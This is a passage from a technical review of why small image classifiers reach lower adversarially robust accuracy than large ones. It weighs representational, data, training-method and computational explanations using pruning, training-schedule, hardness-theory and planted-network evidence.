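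The theory can't supply the missing evidence, because it assumes that the student can't represent $v$. A student that could represent $v$ but learned it too slowly would probably behave the same way, since it would also memorise noise before learning the feature. The experiments that agree with the theory are consistent with either kind of student.

In one experiment, Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and used two of its checkpoints as teachers for new ResNet-18s. The checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy reduced the students' overfitting, while the final, overfitted checkpoint made it worse. Teachers and students had the same architecture and could represent the same functions, so a limit on what the students could represent can't explain why the final checkpoint was the worse teacher.

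### How much of the gap compression accounts for

Pruning gives the clearest evidence that better weights exist when a network is very small and its training from scratch collapses. For the narrow MNIST network, failed training caused nearly the whole gap in robust accuracy. For narrow dense ResNets on CIFAR-10, pruning closed between a tenth and a half of the gap to a full ResNet-18. The rest of that gap may come from a limit on what these networks can represent or from a computational limit, or pruning may also have missed better weights.

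On RobustBench, the PreActResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 58.50% and the WideResNet-70-16 has 66.10%. The best pruned and distilled ResNet-18s score between 50% and 53% under AutoAttack, so they provide no evidence that an 18-layer network could do better than 58.50%. They were also trained on far less data, so it would be unfair to blame compression for their lower scores. None of these pruning studies ran a direct test, which would remove filters from the WideResNet until it was the size of the smaller network and use the same 100 million synthetic images throughout.

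## Whether a small network can be trained to higher robust accuracy directly

Pruning and distillation both start from a large network. A more direct test keeps the small architecture fixed and changes only the training method. As with compression, if a better method removes part of the shortfall, neither a representational nor a computational limit can explain that part. But the training method can explain the gap between sizes only if better training helps small networks more than large ones.

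### Small networks that give one answer for every image

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training with PGD its current form and tested how its results depend on network size. Their smallest MNIST network had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 filters in its second and 64 neurons in its third. They made larger networks by repeatedly doubling all three numbers, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3. With filters of 5 by 5 pixels, the first three networks have about 13,500, 52,500 and 207,000 parameters.

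After adversarial training, the small networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with a sudden jump in robust accuracy, which occurs at about the size of the third network. A larger network, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 neurons, kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on it.

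One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider. The wide version reached 87.3% accuracy on unmodified images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. On both datasets, larger networks had lower loss on attacked training images.

Mądry and colleagues attributed this to capacity. They argued that robust decision boundaries are more complicated, so a small network has to give up ordinary accuracy to gain any robustness. A network that collapses during training and gives every input the same answer seems to support this representational explanation. But pruning has produced a robust MNIST network of the smallest size, so even a network that small can do better than a constant answer.

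### How training gets stuck

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) studies how the training loss changes with the network's weights, and shows that a stronger attack makes this loss harder to minimise.

One of their examples has a single weight $\theta$, a single input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, which falls as $\theta$ becomes more negative. Suppose the attacker can move $x$ by 0.6. The worst input is 1.6 when $\theta$ is positive and 0.4 when it is negative, so the slope of the loss at $\theta = 0$ is 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right. If the attacker can move $x$ by 1.2, the two slopes are −0.1 and 1.1. The loss then rises in both directions from zero, so the best weight is zero and the model's output doesn't depend on the input.

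Liu and colleagues proved both effects more generally. For linear classifiers, a large enough attack makes the all-zero weights optimal, which gives a constant classifier. For smooth nonlinear models, the gradient of the adversarial loss $L_\varepsilon$ obeys

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

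$L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ bound how fast the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the weights and with the input, respectively. The last term doesn't shrink as the two weight settings approach each other, so the gradient can jump, and larger attacks allow larger jumps. Gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to converge to a minimum.

In experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, stronger attacks made the gradients smaller during the first 2,000 updates, and the weights stayed near their random starting values. During the last 2,000 updates, stronger attacks made the gradients larger, which suggests that the weights were still oscillating.

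Narrow networks are also more likely to get permanently stuck during training. A ReLU neuron is "dead" if it outputs zero for every training image. Adversarial training favours dead neurons because no perturbation can change their output. If a whole layer dies, the later layers receive a constant input and the earlier ones receive no gradient, so the network can never recover. If each neuron died independently with probability one half, a layer of 4 neurons would die in one run out of 16, and a layer of 32 in about one out of four billion. Real neurons don't die independently, but the comparison shows why wider layers are less likely to die.

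### Starting with a weak attack

The remedy that Liu and colleagues tested is to begin with a weak attack and strengthen it, an idea that *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) traces back to 2018. In their linear schedule, the attack limit in epoch $d$ of a warm-up period of $D$ epochs is

$$\varepsilon(d) = \min\!\left(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\; \varepsilon_{\max}\,\frac{d}{D}\right).$$

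They set $\varepsilon_{\max}$ to twice the target, so the attack reaches full strength halfway through the period.

They tried this on the same family of MNIST networks, with an attack limit of 0.4. At a constant attack strength, networks with 4 and 8 first-layer filters failed to train. With a linear or cosine-shaped warm-up of the attack strength, both trained and gave competitive results. They used the learning rate that worked best for the constant attack, so the comparison did not favour the warm-up. Warming up the learning rate instead did not bring a similar benefit in their tests on a larger network.

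The training method caused the collapse in these two networks. Both architectures did better with warm-up, which used the same training images and no extra computation, so neither a representational limit, a computational limit nor a shortage of data can explain the collapse. This result doesn't explain the smaller differences that remain between networks that all train successfully.

On CIFAR-10, warm-up helped much less. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with half the usual width, or about 2.8 million parameters. They tested it with AutoPGD, a PGD attack that tunes its own step size. Robust accuracy was 42.7% after training with a constant attack strength and 44.3% after training with the linear schedule. A VGG network gained about half a point. Here too, the original method failed to reach the accuracy these networks could achieve. But the experiment didn't compare several widths,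 so it doesn't show whether small networks gain more.

Letting three checkpoints from one run vote on each image had a larger effect. The half-width ResNet-18 then reached 49.7% with a constant attack and 50.3% with the linear schedule. However, the three checkpoints together have three times as many parameters as one network. The run also reset the learning rate twice, which may have contributed to the gain.

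### Limiting the influence of hopeless images

Collapse may also occur because the usual loss has no upper limit, so a few images that a small network can't protect can dominate training. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Kim and Wang, 2022) addresses this by stopping each attack early. When the network's probability for the correct class falls below a threshold $c$, the method goes back one step and trains on that weaker perturbation. It doesn't perturb images that the network already misclassifies.

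They illustrated the idea with three clusters of points in the plane. One class has clusters centred at (1, 7) and (1, −7), and the other has a single cluster at (−1, 0). The classifier must be a straight line, and the attacker can move a point by 1.6. A vertical line separates the clusters, but it passes so close to them that the attacker can push nearly every point across. A tilted line that misclassifies the bottom cluster still classifies the other two correctly under attack.

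Regular adversarial training did not converge on this task and kept switching between the two kinds of line. The new method settled on the vertical line, which has high ordinary accuracy but almost no robust accuracy. The tilted line would have had a robust accuracy of about 77% with the cluster sizes in this experiment. No straight line is robust for all three clusters, so representation does limit robust accuracy here. But neither training method reliably found the most robust line, so avoiding collapse does not guarantee finding the best robust classifier.

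Kim and Wang report that on MNIST with an attack limit of 0.3, networks with 1, 2 and 4 first-layer filters all collapse under regular adversarial training. With their method, which started from normally trained networks, none collapsed at any threshold above zero.

The table gives their results for two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, measured on the first 1,000 test images with a 100-step PGD attack. The smaller network comes from a beginners' tutorial and has about 62,000 parameters. The larger one has four times as many neurons in its fully connected layers.

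| Training | Smaller network: ordinary | Smaller network: robust | Larger network: ordinary | Larger network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| Regular adversarial | collapsed | collapsed | 49.1% | 31.5% |
| Early-stopped attack, $c = 0.1$ | 57.9% | 25.9% | 61.5% | 27.6% |
| Early-stopped attack, $c = 0.5$ | 64.1% | 6.9% | 70.2% | 11.2% |
| Early-stopped attack, $c = 0.7$ | 67.4% | 0.7% | 72.1% | 4.7% |

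At all three learning rates tested, regular training of the smaller network collapsed to a constant answer, which is right for about 10% of images. This left a gap of about 21 points between the two networks. The gap shrinks to 5.6 points when each network is trained with the method that works better for it, so most of the original gap came from the training method.

The remaining 5.6 points could have any of the four causes. The size of this remainder is also unclear, because each robust accuracy was measured on 1,000 test images and is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. The larger network did better with regular training, so a method that helps a small network can be worse for one that already trains well.

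Kim and Wang also trained four thin residual networks with the threshold $c = 0.7$. Based on the sizes they give relative to a WideResNet-34-10, these have about 0.26, 0.44, 0.63 and 0.81 million parameters. Robust accuracy rose with size, from 26.5% to 29.5%, 32.5% and 34.3%. Few other results cover networks this small. But the same threshold almost eliminated robustness in the two convolutional networks, so these residual networks may be capable of higher robust accuracy, and the series does not favour any one explanation.

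### What gradual growth adds for a ResNet-18

A ResNet-18 doesn't collapse on CIFAR-10, so better training can only improve a network that already works. Ye and colleagues reported a gain of nearly five points in *GRAPE*. It came from two changes, and their other experiments separate the effects of the two.

The first change adds a stabilising term to the loss, which penalises weights whose loss rises sharply when they change slightly and puts more emphasis on images that are easy to attack. The second change is gradual growth. Each of the network's eight blocks starts with a quarter of its usual internal channels. Each growth step makes one block about 15% wider, so a block reaches full width after ten steps. New channels start with output weights of zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's outputs.

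If the network grows in a fixed order, it ends up as a standard ResNet-18. The full method, GRAPE, instead uses a score to choose which block to widen. The score is an estimate of how many independent directions a block's output uses on attacked images, divided by the block's number of internal channels. Some blocks can therefore end up wider or narrower than in a ResNet-18.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Arithmetic per image | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
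|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Score-guided growth only | 0.996 | 0.748 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilising term only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilising term and growth in fixed order | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Stabilising term and score-guided growth (GRAPE) | 1.009 | 0.786 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

The second and third columns are relative to the standard ResNet-18. Growing the same network in a fixed order with the stabilising term gained 4.82 points over plain training. The stabilising term alone gained 4.35 points, and growth added the other 0.47. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is about half a point, and Ye and colleagues give only one figure per method. Their claim that the order in which parameters become available affects the final network therefore rests on a difference that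 could be due to chance. Growth without the stabilising term gained a more convincing 1.58 points, but it also changed the architecture.

Stabilisation gained 4.35 points without additional images, which suggests that plain adversarial training fell short. But Ye and colleagues did not train a larger network with stabilisation. If it helps large networks just as much, the gap between sizes is unchanged. They also used only one dataset and did not run AutoAttack, which might lower the scores by different amounts.

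### Failing on training images and failing on new ones

A network can have low robust accuracy because it doesn't fit its attacked training images, or because it fits them and fails on others. Small networks tend to have the first problem and large ones the second. Li and Li's narrowest WideResNet failed on many of its attacked training images, while their WideResNets with about 11.6 million parameters or more fitted nearly all of theirs. When networks of that size are trained on only the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images, most of their error is on new images.

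Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked shortly after the first planned reduction of the learning rate and then fell for the rest of training. They found this robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. The table gives their results for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

| Dataset | Attack limit | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
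|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best values are slightly too high because Rice and colleagues picked them using test images. Stopping at the right moment still raised robust accuracy about as much as most newer algorithms did. Plain adversarial training reached 56.8% this way, while the published figure for TRADES was 56.6%. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* notes that the original TRADES code also stopped early, lowering the learning rate at the 75th epoch and ending at the 76th. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

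The training labels may be part of the cause. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that a perturbed image keeps its original label even though that label may no longer describe it as well. A network that fits these labels perfectly is partly fitting noise. The paper proves that labelling the perturbed images differently can reduce this noise and robust overfitting.

Changing the loss can also prevent much of the decline. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error and made the learning rate rise and fall smoothly once. The final network was about as good as one chosen by early stopping. The learning rate schedule alone did not help, since a network trained with it and cross-entropy loss still overfitted.

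Robust overfitting supports two of the explanations, too little data and a poor training method, but it does little to explain why small networks do worse. A network must be able to fit its training images closely to overfit, and large networks do this more easily. Rice and colleagues also found that changing the size of the network did not remove robust overfitting. For networks well below a million parameters, a large robust training error is the more pressing problem, and it does not rule out the representational, computational or training-method explanations.

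### When more parameters do not help

A wider network can represent every function that a narrower one of the same design can, because setting the weights of its extra channels to zero reduces it to the narrower network. The error due to limits on what a network can represent is therefore never larger for the wider one. If the wider network has lower robust accuracy, the cause must be the data or the training.

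*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) adversarially trained wide residual networks of several widths. With the ReLU activation function, robust test error at the end of training fell as width increased, then rose, then fell again, a pattern called "double descent". The rise disappeared when the networks used SiLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. At large widths, the ReLU networks at the end of training matched the best SiLU networks of the same width. The rise therefore depended on the activation function, and comparing two ReLU networks from the middle of the range of widths could be misleading about the effect of size.

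How the parameters are arranged also matters. The half-width ResNet-18 that Liu and colleagues trained has fewer parameters than their VGG network, but its robust accuracy under AutoPGD was about a percentage point higher. In *GRAPE*, score-guided growth produced networks that were better than plainly trained ones and had 21% to 25% fewer parameters, with about the same arithmetic per image. Ye and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hanxun Huang and others, which found that narrowing the last stage of a network can improve its robustness.

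These comparisons between designs are harder to interpret than comparisons of width. A ResNet might express better classifiers than a VGG with more parameters, or it might only be easier to train. Either way, parameter count doesn't reliably predict which of two networks will be more robust unless they share a design.

### Trading size for data and computation

More data and longer training also raise the robust accuracy of a fixed architecture. Under AutoAttack, the PreActResNet-18 trained on 100 million synthetic images has robust accuracy about nine points higher than the ResNet-18 that the best pruning method started from. Their training also differed in other ways, so extra data may not explain all nine points. But nine points is more than the gap between that PreActResNet-18 and the WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same synthetic images.

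Later synthetic images and training methods also helped larger networks. On RobustBench, they raised the robust accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10 by 3.9 points and that of the WideResNet-70-16 by 4.6, although the larger network was also trained on more images in the later runs. The gap between them grew from 2.7 to 3.4 points, so these results provide no evidence that better data let the smaller network catch up.

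The formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to test losses gives a rough idea of how far data can replace parameters. The table shows its predictions for synthetic images of perfect quality.

| Parameters | 100 million images | 1 billion images | 10 billion images | Unlimited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 0.760 | 0.701 | 0.666 | 0.617 |
| 36 million | 0.726 | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.583 |
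| 267 million | 0.687 | 0.628 | 0.593 | 0.544 |

Each tenfold increase in data helps less than the one before. For the smallest network, going from 100 million to 1 billion images lowers the loss by 0.059, and going from 1 billion to 10 billion lowers it by 0.035. The values in the columns beyond a few hundred million images are extrapolated beyond the range of the experiments.

According to the formula, the 11-million-parameter network would need about 2.2 billion images to match the loss that the largest network reaches with 100 million. It would train on 22 times as many images with 1/24 as many parameters, so if the arithmetic per image is proportional to the number of parameters, the two runs would use about the same amount of computation. Training both networks on equal data therefore gives the larger one far more computation. When computation is equal, the formula predicts no gap in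 loss between them at this budget.

That advantage disappears as budgets grow. Once the largest network has trained on about 1.9 billion images, the formula predicts a lower loss for it than the smallest could reach with unlimited data. The smaller network also probably needs more than 2.2 billion images to match the first result, because the formula underestimates the loss of small networks trained on plentiful data.

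A small compute budget can thus explain part of the gap in ordinary comparisons, as it did for the vision transformers that Wu and colleagues trained for longer. The gap that remains with unlimited data is harder to attribute. The formula adds a size term to a data term, so the difference between the smallest and largest networks is 0.073 in every column, or about 5.5 points of robust accuracy. This constant difference follows from the form of the equation, so it isn't separate evidence that data can't close the gap.

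If a stabilising term or another change helped small networks more than large ones, a new fit would show a smaller gap between them. One could test this by training several widths of the same design with the best current method, giving each the same total computation and enough fresh images to avoid overfitting, and measuring their robust accuracy with AutoAttack. A smaller gap would suggest that the training method or the compute budget had contributed to the original one. If the gap stayed the same, small networks might be unable to express better classifiers, or every method tried so far might have failed to find them.

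## Tests on tasks where a small robust network is known to exist

When a small network trained on CIFAR-10 is not robust, nobody can tell how robust the best network of its size would have been. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by choosing the weights of a small network, using it to label inputs, and training other networks, called students, on those labels. Suitable weights certainly exist for a student as large as this "planted" network, so if the student fails, the cause must be the data or the training.

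Theorists have also studied how hard it can be, in the worst case, to find the best weights for a very small model. Only some of their hardness results still hold when the learner may return a larger model.

### Fitting a network of one or two neurons

Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that finding the weights with the lowest squared error on a given training set is NP-hard even for a single neuron, the smallest ReLU network. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no such algorithm.

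Training one neuron is computationally hard only when no neuron fits the labels exactly. If one does, each positive label $y$ gives an equation $w \cdot x = y$, and each zero label gives an inequality $w \cdot x \le 0$. Linear programming, which solves such systems, then finds $w$ in polynomial time. With two neurons, the labels alone don't determine the equations and inequalities. A label of 5 could come from either neuron alone or from both together, so training also requires working out which neurons were active on each example. Goel and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of neurons, two or more, the problem is NP-hard even when a network of that size produced the labels.

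A much larger network removes the difficulty. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) considers networks with at least as many hidden neurons as training examples. If the hidden neurons have fixed random weights, solving linear equations for the output weights almost always fits any set of labels. For CIFAR-10, this takes 50,000 neurons and about 154 million weights, the same $Nd$ as in the bounds on robust fitting. Livni and colleagues warn that networks this large will overfit.

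Extra size can also help a learner predict new inputs. Goel and colleagues studied learners that must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best single neuron's error on noisy labels, with inputs and weights of length at most 1. They showed that a proper learner needs time exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$, assuming a new hypothesis about finding dense parts of graphs. An earlier improper learner needs time exponential in only $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the proper learner needs $2^{100}$ steps and the improper learner needs $2^{10}$.

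But letting the learner choose from a larger class of models doesn't always help. Livni and colleagues reviewed results on data labelled by a network with one hidden layer, whose width grows with the input dimension, however slowly. Under a complexity assumption, no efficient learner predicts well on every such task, whatever kind of model it returns.

### When an attacker makes the search harder

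*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) compares ordinary and robust learning for two simple classes of classifier, assuming that each class contains a perfectly robust classifier. Its results involve no attacker.

For linear classifiers, robust learning takes polynomial time, because the attacker's best perturbation is easy to calculate.

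The other class consists of classifiers that output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. A network with one hidden layer computes such a polynomial if its neurons square their weighted sums. Without an attacker, learning is again easy, because one can treat every product $x_ix_j$ as a new input and fit a linear classifier. An attacker, however, must now choose the changes to the inputs jointly. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ both start at zero, the attacker can increase the term $2x_1x_2$ only by moving both in the same direction. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ combinations of directions, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

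This makes it hard to check a given quadratic. Awasthi and colleagues used on the order of $n^2$ labelled points to stop a learner from avoiding this difficulty by finding a different quadratic that is easy to check. Any quadratic that labels all the points correctly must have coefficients close to those of a polynomial chosen in advance. If no efficient randomised algorithm solves NP-hard problems, then no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether some quadratic is robust at all the points. An efficient learner that returned a robust quadratic whenever one existed, and otherwise reported failure, would solve this problem, so under the same assumption no such learner exists. A second version of the result rules out efficient proper learners that guarantee a robust error below 25%.

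Quadratic models come close to fitting the computational explanation. Ordinary learning is easy for them, but no efficient learner is guaranteed to return a robust quadratic model even when one exists. This task uses a standard class of models, unlike the cryptographic task of Garg and colleagues, but its hard data sets are still artificial.

The theorem covers only learners that return a quadratic, and an efficient learner can succeed on the $n^2$ points by returning a larger model. When a perfectly robust quadratic exists, the boxes of allowed perturbations around differently labelled points cannot overlap, so a learner can store every point and pick the label of the nearest one, much like Yang and colleagues' classifier. For $n = 100$, the construction has about 60,000 points with 101 coordinates each, so the full table contains about 6 million numbers, more than a thousand times the roughly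 5,000 coefficients in a quadratic. A small model that isn't a quadratic might also work, since the theorem doesn't rule one out.

Noisy labels make even linear classifiers hard to learn robustly. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, asked for a linear classifier whose robust error is close to a small multiple of the lowest possible, against a slightly weaker attack. Their algorithm builds up a list of training examples to learn from:

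1. It fits a linear classifier to the examples on the list.
2. It picks a random training example that this classifier gets wrong under attack and adds it to the list.
3. If a wrongly labelled example gets onto the list, the run may fail, so the algorithm repeats the whole procedure until one run happens to pick only good examples.

The number of repeats is exponential in the number of picks. If the attacker can change each of the $d$ input values by $\gamma$, a run needs on the order of $\log d/\gamma^2$ picks, which gives a running time of about $d^{1/\gamma^2}$. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the change, a run needs about $1/\gamma^2$ picks, and the exponential part of the running time is $2^{1/\gamma^2}$. For $d = 3{,}072$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, ignoring constants, these are about $10^{349}$ and $10^{30}$ steps.

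Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no proper learner can be much faster against the per-value attack when the reduction in attack strength is small enough. The proof assumes that even approximate versions of a standard logic problem take exponential time. The theorem shows that a per-value attack is computationally harder to resist than a Euclidean one, but not that robust learning is harder than ordinary learning, because proper learning of linear classifiers with noisy labels is already hard without an attacker. They left open whether a learner that returns another kind of model could be much faster, and *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) leaves the same question open for Euclidean distance.

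For some robust tasks, a larger output class does not help. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) starts from any task that is hard to learn without an attacker. As in Nakkiran's harder construction, it appends the label as a clue that an attacker can corrupt. It also repeats each input bit $2k+1$ times, so an attacker who flips $k$ bits cannot change the majority in any group of copies. A robust learner therefore has to solve the original hard task. As with the tasks in World 4, no efficient learner succeeds at any model size.

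### Wider students learn what equal-sized students miss

All of these theorems concern the hardest possible data. Planted networks show how training behaves on more typical examples.

Livni and colleagues generated random inputs of 150 numbers and labelled them with a random network of 60 hidden ReLU neurons. They then trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden neurons by stochastic gradient descent. The smallest was large enough to represent the labelling network exactly, but the wider ones converged much faster.

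Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, isolated the role of the search more completely. Their planted network adds up $k$ ReLU neurons whose weight vectors $v_j$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The student adds up $n$ neurons with weights $w_i$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac12\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max(0,\,v_j\cdot x)\right)^{2}\right].$$

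The average runs over all Gaussian inputs, so the student effectively has unlimited data. If $n \ge k$, it can also represent the planted network, so any failure must come from the optimisation.

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of student and teacher sizes up to 20 neurons. Students the same size as their teacher often got stuck in bad local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, although much better weights exist elsewhere. The chance of getting stuck grew with the size of the networks. Giving the student one extra neuron made these failures much rarer, and with two or more extra neurons they never occurred.

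They also proved that these were real minima, not just places where training had slowed. At each stopping point, a computer confirmed that the slope was almost zero and that the loss curved upwards in every direction. A bound on how quickly this curvature could change then guaranteed a true local minimum nearby. This proved that bad minima exist for equal-sized students at every $k$ from 6 to 20.

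At these sizes, the failures come from the training method rather than a computational limit, because training a slightly wider student and merging its neurons finds the small network that direct training missed. A wider student that reaches zero loss computes the same function as the planted network. Each of its active neurons must therefore point in one of the planted directions, since otherwise its output would bend where the planted network's does not. Adding together the weights of neurons that point the same way then gives a network with exactly $k$ neurons.

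Bad local minima can persist however wide the network is. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives an example with two-dimensional inputs and three planted neurons at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. Student networks of every width from three neurons upwards have a bad local minimum in which all the neurons contribute positively. The theorem does not cover how often gradient descent ends up there, so extra width may still make failure less likely on this task.

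### Where the advantage of width comes from

A wider network starts with more random neurons, so it is more likely that one of them begins close to a useful feature. In ten dimensions, a random direction lies within 45° of a given one with a probability of about 0.75%. With $n$ random neurons and a probability $p$ for each, the chance that at least one starts that close is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The probability that a given feature has a neuron nearby at the start of training is about 36% with 60 neurons and 97% with 480. If the network needs ten perpendicular features and these probabilities are roughly independent, the probability that all ten have a neuron nearby is about 0.004% with 60 neurons and 76% with 480. The requirement is looser in real training, because gradient descent can turn a neuron that starts further away.

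Lucky starting directions can't fully explain Safran and Shamir's results. In ten dimensions, going from 10 neurons to 12 raises the chance that some neuron starts close to a given feature only from about 7% to 9%, yet two extra neurons eliminated the observed failures. Extra neurons probably also help by adding directions in which the weights can change. Where the loss is at a minimum with respect to the old weights, training may still be able to lower it by adjusting the new ones too. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) likewise argues that the loss surface becomes more favourable as a network grows beyond the size it needs.

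For neurons that square their inputs, Livni and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. It adds one neuron at a time, choosing the weights that would lower the training loss fastest. These weights are the leading eigenvector of a matrix, which standard methods compute quickly. After the algorithm has added more than $2\beta k^2/\varepsilon$ neurons, the training loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any $k$-neuron network of this type achieves, where $\beta$ measures how sharply the loss function curves. With $\beta = 1$, $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the algorithm needs about 2,000 neurons to guarantee a loss within 0.1 of the best ten-neuron network, though a better algorithm might return a much smaller network.

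None of these experiments included an attacker. Liu and colleagues showed that strong attacks make the training loss less smooth and can leave narrow networks stuck giving the same answer for every input. Extra width may therefore matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, but these experiments don't measure how much more.

### Planting a robust network

A planted network allows a direct test of this if it is both small and robust. Suppose it has 20 inputs and one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, and the sign of its output gives the label. The experimenter draws random inputs and keeps only those whose label stays the same under every allowed perturbation.

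For a network this small, the check can be exact. If the attacker can change each input value by up to $\varepsilon$, a neuron's weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ can change by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. This bound shows which neurons can switch on or off under an allowed perturbation. If $u$ neurons can switch, there are at most $2^u$ on/off patterns, and the network is linear within each one. Linear programming finds the most damaging perturbation for each pattern. A network with ten neurons requires at most 1,024 such calculations per input.

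The planted network has a robust accuracy of exactly 100% on the inputs that pass the check. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that one can compare a student's answer on a perturbed input with either the original input's label or the planted network's answer on the perturbed input. These can differ in general, but they agree on inputs that pass the check because the planted network's answer never changes within the allowed perturbations.

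The experimenter then adversarially trains students with 5, 10, 20 and 80 hidden neurons. For each width, the experiment varies:

- the amount of data, from 1,000 examples to fresh examples at every step;
- the number of training steps;
- the number of random restarts, with the best run chosen on separate validation data;
- the size of the planted network and its input, to see how quickly the task becomes harder.

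The experimenter should measure every student's robust accuracy with the same attack. If they verified the ten-neuron student exactly but only attacked the 80-neuron one, any perturbations the attack missed would inflate the wider student's score and could create a gap between the two by themselves.

One additional run should start from the planted weights. If adversarial training on fresh data then lowers robust accuracy, the training method is moving the student away from a good solution, not just failing to find one.

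### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predicted gap between the 80-neuron and 10-neuron students if only one explanation applies. In the last column, the students grow in proportion to the planted network.

| Explanation | Small data set, one run | Fresh data at every step | More steps and restarts | Larger planted networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational limit | No gap | No gap | No gap | No gap |
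| Too little data | Gap on test inputs, although both fit the training set | Gap closes | Gap stays | More data needed to close it |
| Training-method failure | Gap on training and test inputs | Gap stays | Gap may close | Another efficient method still closes it |
| Computational limit | Gap on training and test inputs | Gap stays | Gap closes only on small tasks | Cost of closing it grows faster than any fixed power, for every method |

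The representational explanation predicts no gap between the ten-neuron student and larger ones, because the ten-neuron student can represent the planted network. The five-neuron students serve as a comparison because they may be too small to do so. A gap at ten neurons would show that adversarial training can leave small networks less robust than large ones even when the small networks have enough neurons to be robust.

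The last column is the hardest to determine from an experiment. Suppose a student of the planted size succeeds in a single run with probability $q$. A 95% chance of at least one success then requires about $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-q)$ runs. For a planted network with $k$ neurons, the next table compares two invented cases, one where $q$ falls as $1/k^2$ and one where it falls as $2^{-k}$.

| Planted neurons $k$ | Runs needed if $q = 1/k^2$ | Runs needed if $q = 2^{-k}$ |
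|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 95 |
| 10 | 299 | 3,067 |
| 20 | 1,197 | 3.1 million |
| 40 | 4,792 | 3.3 trillion |

The two cases look almost the same at five neurons but differ greatly by 20, so the experiment must cover several sizes. In the $1/k^2$ case, restarting is an efficient method, so there is no computational limit. In the $2^{-k}$ case, restarting takes too many attempts for large networks, but another method might still work.

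The experimenter should therefore also train wide students and then prune or merge them to the size of the planted network. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, direct training became less reliable as networks grew, while training slightly wider students succeeded at every size tested. If robust training showed the same pattern and the wide students compressed well, this would suggest that direct training fails because of the training method. If compression also failed, and the computation it required grew exponentially too, a computational limit would become more plausible.

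### From planted tasks to photographs

Steep growth in the computation required by every method tried can't prove that no efficient algorithm exists, just as failed training runs on CIFAR-10 can't. Finding an efficient method that works would be more conclusive, but only for the task tested. For example, Awasthi and colleagues' theorem concerns the hardest data sets for quadratics, so a randomly planted quadratic might still be easy to learn.

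Random inputs also lack the structure of photographs. One could bring the test closer to CIFAR-10 by planting a small network that already has some robustness on real images. One candidate is the narrowest ResNet that Ye, Xu and colleagues pruned, which was more robust than the same architecture trained from scratch. One could relabel the images with the pruned network's predictions, keep only those whose predicted label provably stays the same under every allowed perturbation, and adversarially train the same architecture from new random weights. The pruned network would have perfect robust accuracy on the remaining images, so a solution of that size would be known to exist.

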